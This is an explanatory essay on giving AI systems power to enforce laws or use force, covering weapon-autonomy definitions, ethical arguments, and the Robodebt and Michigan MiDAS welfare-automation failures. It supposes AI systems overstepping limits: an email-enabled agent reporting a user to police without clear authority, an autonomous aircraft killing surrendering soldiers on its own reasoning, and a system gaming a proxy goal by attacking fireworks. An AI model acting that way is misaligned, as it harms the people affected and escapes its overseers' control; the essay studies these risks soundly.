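# Giving AI systems the power to enforce laws or use force, and the risks of adding that power after deployment

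## What it means to give a machine the power to enforce or to use force

An AI system holds enforcement power when it can impose a consequence on a person for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a frozen account, arrest or injury. Use of force is narrower and means physical action against a person or an object, with a weapon meant to kill or a less-lethal one such as a Taser. Neither power is new to machines. Traffic cameras have generated fines for decades, and warships carry guns that can track and shoot at incoming missiles on their own. But those cameras and guns have done the same job since their owners installed them. A drone, a patrol robot or a language model can enter service to watch, carry or answer questions, and be given a more dangerous job later.

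### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement takes six steps, even when it looks like a single act, such as an officer writing a ticket. Somebody detects a possible breach, identifies the person responsible, decides whether to respond, warns that person, acts, and later hears an appeal. Officers, clerks and judges usually divide these steps among themselves.

A machine can hold any one of the powers involved in enforcement while people keep the rest. A number-plate reader identifies a car and leaves the decision to an officer. A drone with a loudspeaker can deliver a warning that a person wrote. A remote immobiliser stops a stolen car after someone elsewhere has decided to stop it. Software can also rule on parking appeals, the last step in the process. A machine "decides" only in the sense that its output settles the matter unless a person steps in.

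The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog points out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that, for some crimes, machines can also detect the offence, identify the offender and impose the punishment without a human. He thinks the savings are a poor reason to automate that much. Legislators wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officers would sometimes be lenient, and human slowness keeps enforcement of those laws from becoming perfect. He argues that anyone who automates one part of the process should preserve some inefficiency in the system. The number of automated steps therefore matters less than how much inefficiency remains in the others. If a camera sends its reports to a sceptical clerk, for example, the clerk can dismiss some of them, which can't happen if the camera triggers payment demands automatically.

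Warning and appeal are the easiest steps to leave out, because a system can reach its result without them. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a non-binding standard, require both of armed police. Officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning before they shoot, with enough time for the person to heed it. They may skip the warning only where it would endanger someone or would plainly be pointless. Anyone against whom police use force must afterwards have access to an independent process, including a court. A machine that detects, decides and acts within a second leaves no time for a warning unless its designers add it.

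### Capability, access and authority

Suppose a babysitter knows how to drive, and the parents have left the car keys on the kitchen table. She has the capability to take the car and access to it, but not the authority, because nobody has told her she may. Each of the three can change alone. The parents can remove her access by hiding the keys, or give her authority by phoning to say yes. Their permission wouldn't change how well she drives, but it would create a risk that wasn't there before.

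A weapon can also have less authority than capability. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay of July 2026, describes the Altius, a drone from the American defence company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself while a person supervises. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the Altius has found a potential target, a person must make the final call to engage or abort. This limit comes partly from the drone's design and partly from operating procedure, which a commander can change without replacing the drone.

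In one civilian example, the US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for an arrest, search, seizure or civil penalty. In 2026 the department revised its policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons, and no waiver can override a statute or government-wide policy. Within those limits, a waiver could give a tool that only advises the power to decide a case, without any change to its code.

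### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so much of the public argument uses American terms. These come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and its categories depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies the particular person, object or group to attack.

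A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. The machine may still find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact. A "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on its target after launch with no further guidance, also qualifies if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that its seeker, once switched on, will find only the targets the operator chose.

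Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one type, though people often place it midway between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but its design lets a person intervene and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The two main definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do and the other on what it *can* do. A drone like the Altius arguably satisfies both. Just Security resolves the overlap by treating a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets alone. This makes practical sense, since otherwise many weapons that are able but not authorised to do so would count as autonomous. It also means that a weapon can change category when somebody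 changes its orders.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must start each action, or "on the loop", who can stop an action the machine has started. The terms correspond roughly to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. A supervisor on the loop has real control with two minutes to cancel an attack, but very little with two seconds.

The Department of Defense's directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not contain the phrase "in the loop". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), ordered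 an updated directive within 90 days. In early December, however, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Critics such as Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon in the way that landmines or chemical weapons are. Engineers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon. Most definitions include weapons that states already accept as lawful but exclude software that only advises a commander, even where its use may lead to many more civilian deaths. Conn, Assaad and Tessier want regulators to instead examine each function, such as navigation or facial recognition, and how the functions interact.

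*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would broaden the category instead. It argues that because the directive's test concerns what a system does, whatever its physical form, software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under either proposal, an inspector who looks only at the aircraft will miss what matters, because an army can install new targeting software on a drone without changing its airframe or warhead.

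### Police rules and wartime rules

Whether a use of force is lawful depends on which of two bodies of law governs it. Human rights law governs policing, while the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies only in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out the differences in a 2013 report on a meeting of experts from 16 countries.

The law of war presumes a military need to attack enemy combatants, who are lawful targets even when they pose no immediate threat, unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds. Police must show that force is necessary each time they use it, and they may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, when less harmful means have failed or have no prospect of working.

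The rules on proportionality also differ in whose lives count. A soldier must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack, but does not have to count the lives of enemy combatants. A police officer must count the suspect's life as well as the lives of bystanders. Lethal force is disproportionate if the suspect poses no imminent threat of death or serious injury. The duty of precaution also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, while police must try to avoid using force at all.

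In one case that the ICRC put to its experts, a rebel fighter is asleep at home with his family, in territory that the government controls. Under wartime rules, the army may attack him as long as the expected harm to his family is not excessive. Police rules require the government to try to arrest him, because he threatens nobody while he is asleep.

Which rules apply depends on the situation. Most of the experts rejected a test based on whether someone is a soldier or a police officer, since soldiers sometimes do police work and police officers sometimes take part in hostilities. A few experts doubted that human rights law binds armies in wartime at all, but the great majority held that it generally does.

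A machine choosing targets in war must judge, in large part, whether someone is a combatant or a civilian, while one used in policing must judge what someone is about to do and whether anything less than lethal force would stop them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written in support of a treaty against autonomous weapons, stresses how much police judgement depends on cues like tone of voice and facial expression, which software may misread. Even someone more hopeful about the software should accept that success at finding enemy vehicles is poor evidence that a system can tell a frightened man from a dangerous one.

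### Four hard cases

A speed camera that issues fines uses no force, yet it carries out more of the steps in enforcement than many weapons do. It detects a speeding car and identifies it by its plate. If no clerk checks the picture, the system also decides whether to issue a fine and then issues it. A roadside sign may be the only warning, and a court usually hears any appeal. The identification is partial because the camera recognises the car and not the driver, so legislators in many places make the owner answerable. The camera clearly has enforcement power, but that power comes from a legal rule that treats its reading as sufficient proof. If lawmakers repealed the rule, the camera would be only a measuring instrument.

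**A bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers to kill**, as police in Dallas did in 2016, applies lethal force with almost no autonomy. The officer selects the target, drives the robot and sets off the charge. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military, not city police, and it would be little help as a model because it excludes both unarmed platforms and munitions that a person guides by hand. The difficulty lies in the police rules. Under the standard for intentional killing in a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the officer must honestly believe, for example, that the suspect is about to shoot a hostage or detonate a bomb. Distance makes that harder to argue, because an officer at a remote control is not in danger herself and must justify the killing by the danger to other people, including colleagues nearby. She also can't cite her own safety as a reason to skip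 the warning.

A loitering munition that picks its own target is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a commander who sends one to destroy any tank of a certain model has not selected a specific target group, because a model of tank is only a class, and a specific group must be something like one particular formation. The Israeli Harpy, which in the early 1990s could already find and destroy radar emitters, was therefore arguably an autonomous weapon. An example in Just Security is harder to classify. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether a human still selected those targets.

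Even when the definition is clear, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously, because from the outside a strike that a person ordered looks much like one that software started. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U autonomous. CSIS describes the V2U in one passage as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on a single drone, but in another says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

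**A chatbot agent that can report a user to the police**, meaning a language model connected to tools such as email, fits the terms least well. Reporting imposes no consequence, so on a strict reading the agent has no enforcement power. It has, however, detected something, identified someone and decided that the police should know. The significance of this depends on how the police respond. The agent has done no more than an informant does if a detective investigates, but it has in effect made the decision if officers make an arrest on the report alone. The Homeland Security rule against sole reliance on AI is meant to prevent that second outcome. The agent's authority to report is doubtful, because a current model can easily write such a message, and a company may have given it an email account for other purposes without anyone considering whether it may contact the police.

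These distinctions raise the questions of what changes when someone adds such a power to a machine already in use, and who can take that power away.

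## Arguments for and against letting machines use force

The debate over armed machines is mostly about autonomous weapons in war. Many of its central papers appeared between 2007 and 2017, and writers still draw on them. The papers discuss police less often, though several of the arguments also apply to policing.

### Soldiers' fear and anger

The best-known argument for letting machines use force is roboticist Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which begins with evidence of misconduct by soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops deployed to Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely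 to mistreat non-combatants.

Arkin next argues that a machine need not share the causes of this behaviour, since it can work without anger or any drive to protect itself. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites this as a likely factor in the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots may also eventually have better sensors than soldiers, and robots serving alongside troops could report crimes the troops commit.

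Arkin holds machines to the standard of human soldiers, not perfection. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that if machines obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die, and armies might even have a moral duty to use them. He expected machines to reach that level, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards.

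In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to that standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. The law requires him to kill no civilians through negligence, and he could comply. An army that deploys a machine knowing it will sometimes break the rules has accepted those violations in advance, which makes sense only if the total number of dead is all that matters.

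The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks autonomous weapons should be judged by their overall results. Heller (2023) argued that critics compare machines with an ideally clear-sighted and rational soldier who does not exist. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a state may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks machines may pass that test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

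How well the machines perform is disputed. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced one of Heller's accuracy figures, "nearly 95%", to a company's promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Heller conceded that states must not leave such judgements to vendors. Arkin's survey recorded what troops admitted and believed, but not how many civilians died because of soldiers' anger and how many because of honest mistakes. A machine without anger would prevent the deaths caused by anger but could still cause more deaths by mistake.

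### Holding fire

A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot at once because waiting could get her killed. A machine has no life to lose, so it can move closer and fire only after the man has fired. Heyns (2017) takes this example seriously in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, even though he opposes fully autonomous weapons. The law of war presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, and a machine may be better able to respect that presumption because it can wait. The same reasoning applies to police, since an officer who is out of danger has one less reason to shoot.

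This argument supports keeping officers at a distance, though, rather than giving machines autonomy, because an officer steering a robot by remote control can wait just as long. Patience also helps less when the person in danger is a hostage, and an owner who doesn't want to lose an expensive robot may tell it to defend itself.

A more serious worry is that people use force more readily when it puts none of their own side at risk. Sparrow expects states to use unmanned systems more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot can die, which would make war more likely. Arkin's own paper partly supports this. He describes crews in Nevada who bomb Afghanistan and Iraq by remote control, and warns that killing from far away lets people pretend they are not killing human beings. So a machine might shoot less often in each encounter while its owner sends it into many more. None of these papers measures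 which effect is larger.

### Jammed radios and machine-speed combat

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but *Killer Robots* (2007) contains one of the clearest statements of the military case for them. The radio link between a weapon and its operator is vulnerable to jamming, and in a large war the satellites that carry it would be early targets. Submarines must stay silent to avoid detection, which makes remote control difficult. Combat is also getting faster, especially in the air, and may come to leave too little time for a human to decide. A weapon that had to wait for approval would then lose to one that didn't, so once one country fielded the faster kind, every other country would have a strong reason to follow.

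Even if all of this is true, it shows only that autonomy is useful, not that it is right. The advantage is also relative, so a treaty that bound every side could remove much of it. Sparrow suggests that a treaty may be the only way to stop the race. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce one, and points out that the Pope banned the crossbow in 1139 with little success.

Speed is also a danger, because opposing weapons that react to each other could start or widen a war before any political leader had chosen to fight. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compares this risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs worsened a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index.

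Jamming also justifies less autonomy than people often claim. If an operator has already picked a particular tank, a drone can still hit it after losing the signal and remain a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs full autonomy only if it must find new targets by itself. The jamming argument does not apply to most police work, because suspects rarely jam radios and a patrol robot that loses its signal can simply stop.

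### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's own objection, also from 2007, starts with an imaginary war crime in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would stand trial, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft made the decision.

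His first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He then considers three candidates for this responsibility and rejects each.

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it will do things that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
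- **The commanding officer** normally answers for a weapon that goes astray, such as a shell that lands in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more freely a machine chooses, the less the officer controls what it does, and the less fair it is to punish her for it.
- **The machine** cannot be blamed unless it can be punished, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow thinks no machine in prospect meets that condition.

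Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to be blamed.

Arkin answers that a robot has no moral agency, so the law should treat it like any other weapon and hold a human responsible. This restates the rule Sparrow thinks is unfair without showing that it is fair. It would be better for an officer to accept responsibility, before the launch, for whatever the machine does. She could hardly complain of unfairness if she knew the risk and agreed to bear it. This comes close to satisfying Sparrow's premise, which requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". The families of the dead would know who was responsible, although perhaps not why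 the machine targeted their relative.

Sparrow has since become less sure of the argument. In 2016 he suspected that it applies only to weapons with a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have, since some of them merely carry out their commanders' intentions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The responsibility gap looks small for a drone that compares shapes with a list of enemy vehicles, but it would be larger for a weapon run by an AI agent that learns and makes its own plans. In practice, responsibility may also be spread across so many people that, as Heyns warns, no one is in effect responsible.

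### The dignity argument

Heyns separates two questions about machines that use force, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The answer to the first would be yes for a machine that attacked only lawful targets, but according to the dignity argument, even that machine should not decide to kill. The reasoning is that killing is a grave act that can be justified only if whoever decides on it understands what it means to end a life, and a machine doesn't understand this.

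Schwarz and Renic argue that machines lack an understanding of killing that even a soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there has, and that the soldier can take responsibility for it. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), appeal to Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. Asaro turns the objection into a legal duty on people and states not to let a machine start lethal force unless a human has judged, in that particular case, that the force is legitimate.

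One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine doesn't know what killing is. The obvious reply is that the person who launches the machine does the killing, and that person knows what killing is. Sparrow finds this reply hard to dismiss. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published response to Sparrow's paper of the same name, concludes that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether a quick death from a precise weapon might be more dignified than a slow one from a crude weapon.

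Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Soldiers may not mutilate a corpse, for example, because doing so expresses contempt, even though the dead can't suffer. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and reads it as a sign that most people see such killing as contemptuous too. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty, but admits that it is a weaker foundation than critics would like. It is weaker partly because conventions change, and a public used to armed robots might stop objecting. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, instead describes the problem as violence by something that isn't conscious against someone who is. This objection doesn't depend on public opinion, but it seems to apply to landmines as well.

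Heller poses the hardest question for all these versions of the objection, which is what would be morally wrong with using machines if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heyns answers that full autonomy should be forbidden even then. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that, in that case, some people will die whom a machine would have spared. This is the fundamental disagreement between the two sides, and testing a weapon will not resolve it.

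### Proportionality and judgement

The proportionality rule in the law of war, which requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, is hard to apply by formula. The advantage depends on what the target is for, whether the attacker could achieve the same thing another way, and what will happen if the attacker waits. It also changes during a battle. Destroying a bridge may bring little advantage until enemy tanks start towards it. Lawyers interpret the rule with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith", as Heyns notes, and ask what a reasonable commander would do. Critics conclude that nobody can write instructions in advance that would let a machine apply the rule.

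Designers may be tempted to give the machine a goal that is easier to measure than the one they intend. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine that a system ordered to reduce the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. They cite no real weapon doing this, so the example illustrates how such a failure could happen without showing how likely it is.

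A commander can get round the problem by judging proportionality beforehand and confining the machine to a "kill box", such as a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. Sparrow agrees that this could make some autonomous attacks acceptable. But as Heyns points out, a person has then made the proportionality decision, and the machine only carries it out.

Heller replies that the law of war mostly relies on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or a white flag, and that machines can learn to recognise them. Recognising such signs helps a machine tell soldiers from civilians, but it helps much less with judging proportionality, because the military value of a bridge isn't visible in a picture of it.

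The claim that judgement can't be written down has also weakened. Current AI systems learn from examples, and a language model can give a reasoned answer about a situation that nobody described to it in advance. In 2016 Sparrow thought these judgements would require something like human-level general intelligence, which seems much less remote now. It is still hard to check whether a machine judges well, because experienced officers disagree about difficult cases and testers have no agreed set of right answers. Human commanders can't be tested that way either, but a court can at least ask them to explain their decisions.

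### A missile-defence gun and a sentry gun

The arguments are easier to judge when applied to particular weapons. The speed argument is strongest for a gun that fires only at incoming rockets, like the American navy's Phalanx, because a rocket may arrive before a person could approve the shot.

The objections are weak against a defensive gun that shoots down missiles. The gun isn't aimed at a person, so the dignity argument hardly applies. Its behaviour is predictable enough that the officer who switches it on can answer for it, and Sparrow sets Phalanx apart as an automatic system for much the same reason. Proportionality still matters if debris could fall on a town, but the commander can consider that when she decides where to put the gun. The gun could also mistake an airliner for a missile, which is a good reason to test it carefully and limit where it operates. *Ethical and legal case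 against autonomy in weapons systems* accepts full autonomy for some defensive weapons aimed at objects but opposes it for lethal ones.

A gun could also stand at a border and fire at people who cross a line. Arkin's *Counterpoint* lists guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone among the narrow missions that might suit autonomous weapons. Few civilians are there, and the gun can wait and give warnings. But the argument from speed mostly doesn't apply, because people on foot approach slowly enough for a guard watching through a camera to decide whether to fire. Jamming also matters less, since the army can connect a fixed gun by cable.

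The machine would still have to tell whether the person crossing is an attacker, a defector or a lost farmer. Heller thinks that a machine can learn to recognise surrender from visible signs such as raised hands. Sparrow points to a harder case, a badly wounded soldier who gives no signal and looks much like one lying in ambush.

Making this gun more discerning can widen the responsibility gap. If it fires at anything warm that moves, it works much like a landmine, and the commander who installed it is clearly to blame for the farmer's death. If it is designed to assess each person's intentions, it may spare the farmer, but its choices are harder to predict and the commander's responsibility for them is less clear. The dignity argument applies fully to both versions.

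Asaro also extends his principle to border control and to guarding prisoners, where police rules normally apply. Those rules don't allow killing someone for climbing a fence, so a gun that fires at everyone who crosses would be unlawful even if it never misidentified a person.

### What better technology would change

Better sensors and more testing could answer the complaint that machines confuse civilians with soldiers. Heller says he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if it turned out that machines would never obey the law as well as people do. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners not to base their case mainly on targeting errors, because engineers may fix them and because the complaint suggests that killing soldiers by machine is fine as long as civilians are safe.

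Greater accuracy would not answer the dignity argument. Better technology could even widen the responsibility gap, since a more capable machine may make more choices that its commander didn't foresee. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by deciding in advance who must answer for the machine. Better technology might answer part of the proportionality objection. Machines may become good at predicting civilian deaths and even at weighing them against military advantage, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks that only an accountable human has the right to make that judgment.

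### Less-lethal force

Most of these objections also apply, in a milder form, to a robot with a Taser or tear gas. Heyns suggests dropping the word "lethal" from discussions of autonomous weapons, because some of the same issues arise when police use less-lethal weapons. Asaro thinks similar arguments might apply to automated arrest and detention.

The dignity argument is weaker when a machine isn't meant to kill, because its failure to understand killing matters less. A person stunned by a robot may still feel treated as an object, though. The responsibility gap is also easier to narrow, because a law can require a city to pay anyone its robot wrongly shocks, whether or not any official was at fault. The city can also pay the family of someone its robot killed, but that does far less to make up for the harm.

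Judgement is hardly any easier. Police must still decide whether each use of force is necessary, and they usually can't clear the street of bystanders first. The harm also depends on circumstances that the weapon's label doesn't cover. A man standing on grass would probably survive a Taser shock, but on a roof the same shock could make him fall to his death.

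## Automated law enforcement without physical force

Automated enforcement can do serious harm without physical force. In the 2010s, government systems in Australia and the US state of Michigan wrongly accused large numbers of people of taking welfare money they weren't entitled to, and took the supposed debts out of their benefits, wages or tax refunds. Both systems used simple rules, not modern AI, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

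### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits have to declare what they earn each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. For years the Department of Human Services compared these declarations with what employers had told the tax office, and treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and contacted the people concerned. If that didn't explain the gap, they asked the employers for exact pay details before the department decided whether to claim a debt.

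In 2015 the government began replacing this process with an automated one, which became known as Robodebt. A royal commission later investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The department told people to go online and explain mismatches that were sometimes five years old. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain the mismatch, software divided the pay their employer had reported, often for a whole year, evenly among the fortnights. In any fortnight where this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded a debt.

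Averaging works for people on a steady wage but not for people whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job and spends the next six months on benefits. She truthfully declares no income while out of work. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she declared nothing. The software then bills her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

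The person billed had to prove the bill wrong, and many people couldn't. The department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income figure, with no warning that the software would average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The department could also add a 10% penalty.

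Computers had been detecting mismatches for years, but an officer had to review a mismatch before it became a debt. Robodebt removed that review, so a mismatch led to a debt unless the accused person could disprove it. Without officers to slow it down, the department could also accuse far more people. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year.

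CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm" that Robodebt did. Automation was not the only cause, because the same bad rule could produce false debts when staff applied it. A version that staff ran by hand in 2015 also relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. But under the older process, officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it matched what they had earned.

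Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlements on what people actually earn each fortnight, which an annual figure can't show. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised this problem in 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. Officials then gave a false account to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of government agencies, who concluded in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one for misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other for misleading the ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

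The welfare appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaged income couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The scheme ended only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averages in November, nearly three years after the press began widely reporting false debts.

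*Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry's report, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, bringing the government's costs above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The royal commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

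The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when a machine makes decisions about them, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing the rules might have exposed the scheme's income averaging within weeks. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and an early critic of the scheme, thinks the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems.

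### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan automated accusations of fraud with a system called MiDAS. Fraud is harder to establish than the debts alleged under Robodebt because it depends on what someone intended.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for claimants whose account of their work didn't match their employer's. According to the judge in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit over the system in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a mismatch triggered a flag and then a questionnaire, after which the software decided whether the person had committed fraud. It could also start collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

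The decision followed a logic tree, a fixed series of branching rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeal in the same dispute, the system found fraud whenever someone failed to return the questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers. Failing to respond is weak evidence of dishonesty when people may not have seen the questionnaire. An earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes how the agency posted questionnaires to online accounts, some of them dormant, and how the system sometimes failed to send them at all. Because MiDAS searched six years of old claims, many of the people it accused had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to log in. Those who did log in could be asked whether they had lied on purpose without being told why the agency suspected them.

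In Michigan, the penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. No employee judged whether a mismatch was a lie, an honest mistake or the employer's error.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an error rate of 93% among the reviewed cases.

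Staff had played some part in another batch of about 28,000 cases. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Human involvement therefore seems to have helped, although the two batches may have differed in other ways. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, may explain some of the remaining errors. Adding an employee to the process does little good if she has no time to investigate or sees only the evidence the software has selected.

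The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Seventeen months later, in January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection on the computer's earlier decisions unless staff had reviewed and confirmed the individual case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

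### AI agents and perfect enforcement

Robodebt and MiDAS could only apply rules that someone had written. An AI agent could read a claimant's letters and contact her former employer, which might have prevented many of the false accusations. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers the dangers that would remain even if such agents became extremely good at enforcing the law.

Noam Kolt, a law professor, describes AI agents that look for benefit fraud and tax evasion, or watch street cameras and issue traffic tickets. Governments may eventually let them choose which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Officials have too little time and attention to catch most offenders. Huge numbers of agents working at superhuman speed could remove that limit and lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and punish even the most minor offence.

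Kolt mainly objects that people would lose the ability to resist unjust laws, including through civil disobedience. People can also resist a law by breaking it in private. The software developer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that American states might never have legalised same-sex relationships or marijuana if the police had caught every offender, because the public would have had no experience of either that could change its mind.

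Perfect enforcement could also make it harder to reform laws through the courts. Kolt imagines agents punishing people who want to challenge a law before they can make their case. Robodebt only partly supports this worry. The department collected unlawful debts for years while objections made their way through the system. But enforcement can also give people a reason to go to court and the legal standing to do so. The two people whose lawsuits ended the scheme could sue because the department had demanded money from them.

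Much of the delay came from how the department handled people who challenged their debts. When one of them, Masterton, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. Capable agents could make this tactic routine by predicting which challengers were likely to win and canceling their debts early, while keeping the rule in place for everyone else.

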